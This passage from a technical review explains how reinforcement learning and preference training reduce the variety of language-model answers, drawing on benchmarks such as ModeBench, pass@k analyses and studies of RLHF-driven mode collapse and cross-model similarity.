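A language model is a policy that chooses one token at a time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. In RLVR, the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the finished answer. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, usually 8 or 16 answers to the same problem. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A limit removes the incentive to change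 an answer's probability by more than about 20% in one step.

Variants of GRPO differ mainly in how they scale an answer's advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 under Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. It has an advantage of 1.73 under standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, and 3 under MaxRL, which divides by the average instead. In all three, the advantage doesn't depend on which correct answer the model gave.

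These experiments test the effect of training more cleanly than most of those in robotics. The network is the same before and after, and all correct answers earn the same reward, so neither a change of architecture nor a difference in reward can explain a loss of variety among them. (A network's limits can still make some mixtures hard to learn, as in Dymetman's three-token example.)

### Counting different correct answers

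It is often unclear whether two correct answers are really different. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem with ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per problem at the easiest of five levels.

| Task | What the model must do | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions |
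| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no linked points match | Any colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose algebra steps that solve an equation | The intermediate equations | 5 |
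| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

In one Countdown problem, for example, 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 both make 18.

The most obvious measure of variety, the number of different correct answers in, say, eight attempts, also rises with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. In eight attempts, it gives an average of 1.14 different correct answers. A second model, which is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and the other 10%, averages 1.57, although its correct answers are much less varied.

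d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If a share $q_c$ of the correct answers uses solution $c$, then

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

The first model's PCMD is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the second's is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives an effective number of solutions, here 2 and 1.22. (This gives less weight to rare solutions than the entropy-based number, which is 1.38 for a 90/10 split.)

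### Variety before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 384 problems of each type, going through them eight times, and tested it on 128 others. They used three training methods (GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL) on five tasks, with five seeds each. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

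The loss was even larger in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the number of correct solutions beyond the first in eight attempts fell by 98% to 99%. In Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-1B, a model from another family, it fell by 42% to 72%. The rewards were the same, so the network may affect how severe the narrowing is. But the 3B model also trained with a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps, which could explain part of the difference. When the experimenters cut the 0.5B model's learning rate to a quarter, its final PCMD was 0.06 on graph colouring and 0.08 on PantryPlan, up from almost zero.

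Some of the smallest model's narrowness also reflects stalled training. On the Python task, only 1.5% of its groups of answers under Dr. GRPO contained both correct and wrong answers, and the other groups produced no update. Each of the five runs ended up repeating a single response to each problem, often a wrong one.

### Practising stored solutions

To counter this loss, the experimenters used replay, the method described earlier in which a model keeps practising one stored example of each correct solution it has found. They stored up to 16 solutions per problem and, at each update, also trained the model on all of one problem's stored solutions with equal weight. The reward and the network stay the same, but replay adds a term to the training objective. The table shows how much it improved average results compared with the same training without it. (Pass@8 is the chance that at least one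 of eight answers is correct.)

| Model | Added to | Gain in pass@8 | Gain in PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Additional training without replay didn't have the same effect. With 50% more sampled answers, Dr. GRPO's average PCMD on the 0.5B model stayed below 0.02, compared with about 0.38 with replay.

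Storing just one solution per problem raised PCMD from 0.004 to 0.218, which is more than half of the gain in variety from the full method, which reached 0.372. With only one stored solution there is nothing to balance, so part of replay's benefit must come from something else. Replay may keep the model learning when its own samples provide no signal. Balancing still matters, because giving stored solutions equal weight preserved more of them than weighting them by how often the model found them.

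The extra solutions were useful when the task changed. In one test, d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers, banned something, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and by 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. It made almost no difference on MathIR, where the model usually produced only one method even with replay.

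An ordinary KL penalty preserved variety where the original model already had it. On PantryPlan, the untrained 0.5B model had a PCMD of 0.91, and training with a strong penalty (β = 0.3) kept it at 0.93, with slightly better pass@8 than replay. On MathIR, pass@8 was 0.21 with the same penalty, compared with 0.82 for replay. This fits the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions but improves less when the penalty is strong.

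The method that Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 changes the KL penalty, but it also works partly by replay. Before training, it finds problems that the initial model almost always solves and stores one correct answer to each. It then trains the model on the harder problems with reward alone, and on the easy ones with only a divergence penalty calculated from the stored answers. With forward KL, reducing that penalty means making the stored answers more likely.

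Li and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with the usual reverse KL, or with no KL term, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Models trained with forward KL did better, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to cover all of the original model's solutions. But the reverse KL runs, unlike the forward KL runs, didn't practise on stored correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction. d'Aliberti and colleagues' result with one stored solution suggests that this practice alone could account for much of the gain.

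### Released models are narrow too

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On average, none reached 1.5 effective solutions per problem. On the harder graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings.

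Sampling more didn't help much. After 512 attempts per problem, the model had found an average of 1.7 colourings at that level, and 1.3 out of about 355 solutions in Python.

These results show how narrow the finished models are, but not why, because they include no measurements from earlier in training and the companies' training methods differ. The prompt also affected how many different solutions a model gave. When the experimenters removed hints about how to solve the MathIR problems, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol included almost one more solution on average. Different models often preferred different solutions, so four answers from each of two models covered more solutions than eight answers from either one did on average.

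Reinforcement learning may not be the training stage that removes the most variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

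| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | RLVR | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety through training to imitate reasoning from just two other models. RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of its variety. Narrow examples can therefore cause more narrowing than a reward that treats correct answers equally, as training on single moves did in tic-tac-toe.

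But this measure also counts wrong answers, so a model that makes many different mistakes looks diverse. RL-Zero models solved only 49% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%. The Instruct version's RLVR stage also removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, far more than its average of 5%. RL-Zero's high figure is therefore compatible with the losses on ModeBench, which counts only correct answers.

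### Losing methods or settling on one wording

A model can become more predictable without losing a method. Suppose it solves a geometry problem with coordinates half the time and with similar triangles the other half, and has ten equally likely wordings for each method. The entropy of its answers is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. If it settles on one wording per method, the entropy falls to 1 bit, but it still has both methods. If it drops one method and keeps all ten wordings of the other, the entropy falls only to 3.3 bits, even though losing a method is more serious than losing wordings.

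Yu and colleagues tested this distinction by sorting valid solutions by their main method, with a human check. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six versions of RLVR and compared the effective number of methods before and after. All the trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of that number. With GTPO, one of the six versions, token entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the effective number of methods stayed at 84% of its original value at 3B and 86% at 7B. Token entropy alone would have greatly overstated the loss of methods. Yu and colleagues didn't measure variety in wording within a method, so they can't say how much of the fall in entropy came from standardised wording.

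These losses are much smaller than those on ModeBench. Yu and colleagues trained their models once on each of 8,000 problems, while ModeBench trained its models eight times on each of 384 problems. Repetition could explain the difference, since each pass over a problem can reinforce the answer the model already gives most often. The tasks also differed, and Yu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

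### Why pass@k can fall

Many studies don't identify solutions at all and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem the model solves with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

After RLVR, pass@1 usually rises, but pass@k for large *k* sometimes falls below the original model's. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@64 is 86%. If training changes those chances to 90% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 53%, because the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 64 attempts drops from 73% to 6%.

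Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a result the paper calls decisive. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the drop in pass@64 could be a single problem (the scores match 20 and 19 out of 30).

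Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model gets one answer right out of eight, a rough estimate of its success rate is 1/8, and at that rate its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the answers it already gives most often.

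Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

They then trained separate models, each only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on two test sets. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the falls were larger at higher success rates. The reward for each answer was the same, so the different results came from which problems the model practised on.

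A model can solve a problem once in eight attempts without being able to solve it reliably. If its chance of success on each attempt is 0.5%, it will occasionally succeed once in eight, but its pass@256 is only 72%. Yuan and colleagues allow for this in their own method, which weights each problem based on how much pass@k is likely to rise with more practice. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method.

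| Test set | Pass@1, original → weighted | Pass@256, original | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% → 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% → 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method also reduces the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones, so problem selection may not explain all of the improvement. Stopping after five passes gave some of the same benefit without the method.

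When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the update has no correct answer to reinforce and can only make the wrong ones less likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that such penalties can narrow a model, because making a wrong token less likely raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the wrong token has a probability of 20%, token A 60% and token B 5%, A's logit rises twelve times as much as B's.

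The two findings are compatible. When the model's most likely answer is correct, penalising wrong answers mostly makes that answer even more likely. If all the sampled answers are wrong, the penalties lower the probability of the most likely ones and raise that of others. Whenever an answer is wrong, Wang and colleagues' remedy raises the combined probability of the tokens that were most likely under the original model. But this increase is also proportional to current probability, so it does little for alternatives that have already become very rare.

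A lower pass@k doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. In the earlier example, the model's chance of solving the second problem fell to 0.1%, but it would still have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. The average can also hide gains on individual problems. Yuan and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved during training, while a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Chance would produce some of these changes, because a model with a 0.1% success rate fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The rise in pass@256 after training on unsolved problems is better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. A fall in pass@64 still matters, though, to someone who can run only 64 attempts.

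A model can have a high pass@k without giving varied solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every graph problem at the harder level, usually with the same colouring on each attempt at a given problem.

### When accuracy collapses as well

In some long training runs, accuracy rises and then drops abruptly. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, attribute the drop to the loss of strategies. They count two answers as the same strategy if an update that favours one also favours the other and both respond similarly to updates on other answers. On MATH-500, these links were much stronger between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different methods.

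They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, training for reward concentrates nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. They also derive a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs across a test set to reach a given accuracy. When training pushes the model below that minimum, accuracy has to fall.

The second part is harder to reconcile with other results. GPT-5.6 Sol answered graph problems with perfect accuracy, but its colourings hardly varied. Colourings aren't strategies in Huang and colleagues' sense, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a model can repeat itself and remain accurate.

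Accuracy can also collapse simply because the model's answers grow too long. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box dropped from 95% to 1%. Once nearly every answer fails, the model has almost no successes to learn from.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, gives better evidence that preserving strategies helps. Another language model writes four short hints for each training problem, each suggesting a different method. The model being trained answers the problem with each hint, and a balancing term added to the objective keeps any one method from gaining probability much faster than the others. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with GRPO, and adding only the hints left the score unchanged.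 Adding the balancing term as well raised it to 56.7%, so the hints alone can't explain the gain.

Accuracy collapsed in both the Qwen and Phi model families and under five training recipes, including two with divergence penalties, so the problem isn't limited to one model or algorithm. But both families use transformers that generate one token at a time, so the comparison can't show whether a different architecture would narrow less.

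## Language models trained on human preferences

A program can't check whether a poem or a summary is correct, because many different ones would be acceptable. For such tasks, developers train a second network to predict which responses people prefer, and use its score as the reward. This network rarely gives two responses the same score, and it may score one kind of response higher than others.

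### From preferences to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate examples of good responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A copy of the network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score.
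3. The SFT model trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons instead of first training a reward model. It makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

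$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

If 60% of people prefer A, an accurate reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy then multiplies the original ratio of A to B by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so people would almost never get B even though 40% of them prefer it. Even a 51:49 preference changes the ratio by a factor of 2.2. The distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues warned about can therefore happen without any mistake in the reward model or in training.

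### The model that kept choosing 97

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Janus, describes the odd behaviour of an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, OpenAI's older davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The newer model gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. With other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, and the probability of that answer ranged from about 10% to 70%.

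The model was rigid as well as repetitive. It answered "Are bugs real?" by explaining that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When Janus rewrote part of the answer, the model usually adapted for a while and then returned to much the same ending. Raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities, barely changed the answers until the text turned into nonsense.

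Janus blamed RLHF, including in the post's original title. This was a natural guess, since reinforcement learning often reduces entropy. Janus also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model that researchers had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Every story it wrote ended up describing a wedding party. The reward probably does explain that case, because wedding parties evidently scored higher than other endings.

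But text-davinci-002 hadn't been through RLHF. Janus corrected the post in November 2022 after hearing this from several sources. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, according to Conjecture's follow-up. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have caused the behaviour in that model, but people's ratings could have, because they influenced which samples the model learned to imitate.

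The follow-up, from March 2023, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. On Janus's first prompt, it did not collapse to 97. The other prompts included a conversation in which a friendly assistant thinks of an integer, a request for a number "uniformly at random", and two imitations of a computer session in which a program prints a random number. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models.

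The follow-up also questioned another of Janus's examples, in which text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer by having the lawyer leave. The older davinci model, which had no such tuning, also wrote a departure in six of ten attempts. However, the temperature was only 0.3, and low temperatures make any model more repetitive.

These tests had other limits. Nearly all of them measured a single token, the number, and OpenAI's interface didn't show the probability of every token. The computer-session prompts were also unlikely to expose a collapse, since Janus had found that imitating Python made even text-davinci-002 choose numbers fairly evenly. Readers pointed out that davinci wasn't the base model for the two newer models. Adding the correct base model, code-davinci-002, changed little, except that there was no longer any prompt on which the base model clearly had the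 lowest entropy.

The commenter who raised the wedding-party objection to token entropy had spent hours writing poetry with these models and found text-davinci-003 more collapsed than text-davinci-002. It kept producing greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and form. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The follow-up's author had tried this and given up because the embeddings put similar texts far apart.

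### A controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, could make a cleaner comparison because they trained their own summarisation models. They used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. For each base model, they compared three methods:

- SFT on the example summaries;
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model, with β = 0.05;
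- best-of-n, which samples several summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Best-of-n uses the reward without any reinforcement learning, so it can help to separate the two.

They measured diversity within prompts by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and across prompts by taking one summary of each post. The table gives the results for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model. Higher scores mean more diversity. The last measure counts contradictions between summaries as diversity and subtracts cases where one summary implies another, so it can be negative.

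| Measure | Within prompts: SFT | Within prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logical difference | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The loss of variety among answers to the same prompt is very large, and it appeared at all five sizes of OPT. LLaMA 7B, the main model in the study, also lost much of its variety in wording and meaning, though not on the logical measure. Each RLHF model started as the SFT model, so the loss must have happened during reinforcement learning.

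The evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike is much weaker. In the smallest OPT model, RLHF lowered the difference in meaning between answers from 0.73 to 0.63, but in the largest it made no difference. In LLaMA, the gap was small. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes collapse across prompts.

They point out that the reward model can't fully explain the drop in diversity across prompts, because best-of-n used the same reward model and kept about as much diversity as SFT in the LLaMA experiments. But they did not report best-of-n's diversity within prompts, where RLHF had its largest effect. Best-of-n also limits how much the reward can change the output. It can make a summary at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. So the reward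 could still account for much of the loss within prompts.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties led to worse summaries and less variety among the outputs for each prompt. This was surprising because, at the optimum, a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, which was more varied. The result is hard to explain if training reached the optimum each time, so the learning process probably contributed to the narrowing.

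RLHF did improve quality. GPT-4 rated summaries from RLHF models above those from SFT models, and in a separate instruction-following task, RLHF models handled unfamiliar multi-step requests better. The large loss of variety was found only in summaries. Initial tests on the instruction-following task found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures were designed for short texts.

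### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base models, so their comparison can't show how much SFT had already reduced it. In the Olmo 3 models, diversity fell most during SFT on average, as the previous section described. The loss was especially clear in creative writing, where Karouzos and colleagues measured the effective number of different stories among 16 written from the same prompt. It was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

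However, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote stories about as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only about half the time.

The Think model's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This supports the objection to using token entropy, because someone measuring only wording would have concluded that training made the model more diverse.

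Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of Think's loss of diversity to its narrow examples. The Instruct version was trained further from Think's SFT model, on examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity before its own preference training. This suggests that broader examples help, but the new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning.

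DPO probably reduced variety less in Think than in Instruct because Think's outputs were already less varied before DPO. The reinforcement learning stage that followed used verifiable rewards, so we can't tell from these models what effect a learned reward model would have had at that stage.

Other models lose variety at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the largest loss comes at SFT in some model families and at DPO in others. It also reports that some models are more varied than the texts they are meant to match, so collapse isn't inevitable.

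### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that language models become narrow partly because raters tend to like familiar text, and their comparisons train the reward model to favour it.

The formula for the KL optimum shows why even a slight bias could matter. Suppose a response's reward is its quality $u_i$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \ln q_i$, where $q_i$ is its probability under the reference model. The best policy is then

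$$p^*_i \propto q_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{u_i/\beta}.$$

The bonus raises the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good responses to the power 1 + α/β; without it, the ratio would stay the same. With α = 0.1, raters would choose the likelier of two equally good responses only 56% of the time, even if it were ten times as likely as the other. But with the same α and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, which turns an original ratio of 5:3 into 125:27, or about 82:18. With β = 0.01, the ratio becomes about 276:1.

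Zhang, Yu and colleagues report finding this bias in existing preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to favour responses that are more probable under base models, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because a perfect estimate of people's preferences would include it.

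However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. Typical text may be easier to read, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it, although the effect on variety would be the same. The bias also can't explain every loss of variety, since Olmo 3's Think version lost most of its variety before it was trained on any comparisons. A direct test of the bias would remove the familiarity bonus from the reward, repeat the same training and measure how much variety returned.

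*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model to state a probability distribution over responses, a remedy that needs no retraining. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studies the difference between stating a distribution and drawing from it. On prompts that called for an even choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases, the gap between logits was more than 14, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another. A temperature of 2 would halve a gap of 14 but still leave a ratio of about 1,100 to one. This may be why raising the temperature had so little effect for Janus.

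The paper links the failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The output layer doesn't cause it, because a softmax can easily represent an even choice.

### Similar answers from different developers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models from different developers also resemble one another. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, and they describe 25 of the models in detail. They measured the similarity of two responses by comparing their embeddings, where a score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.81.

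Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these numbers need a better baseline. The original baseline was pairs of responses to different prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The similarity is therefore real, but much of it comes from answering the same question.

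They also disputed the best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 responses from 15 other models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver. Some responses offered several metaphors. They describe this as one dominant answer with a long tail of less common ones. The responses still relied heavily on rivers, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

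Asking for something less obvious helped somewhat. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of classifiable responses. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

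Chance alone is unlikely to explain why so many models choose the river. AlphaZero's training runs split two against two between good replies to the Ruy Lopez when the choice was down to chance, and language models from different developers often preferred different solutions on ModeBench. Agreement on the river suggests a shared influence, which could be similar web text, imitation of one another's outputs or raters with similar tastes. Winner-take-all learning could then strengthen whichever answer the models already favoured.

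Reward models might add to the problem by scoring equally good responses differently. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human ratings among responses whose average ratings were similar. This is partly a statistical effect, because correlations usually fall when the range of ratings shrinks, even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. But when the KL penalty is weak, even small errors can lead the trained model to strongly favour one of two equally good responses.

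An observer can't distinguish these explanations by looking at finished models, because models would share favourites under any of them. Two developers' models may differ at once in data, raters, reward, learning algorithm and network, and developers disclose little about most of these. Without the base model, an observer can't even tell whether the preference for rivers arose before or after preference training. Jiang and colleagues therefore leave the cause open.

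Researchers with access to the training data can sometimes trace a model's habit to its source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data that one open model's developers had used after its initial training.
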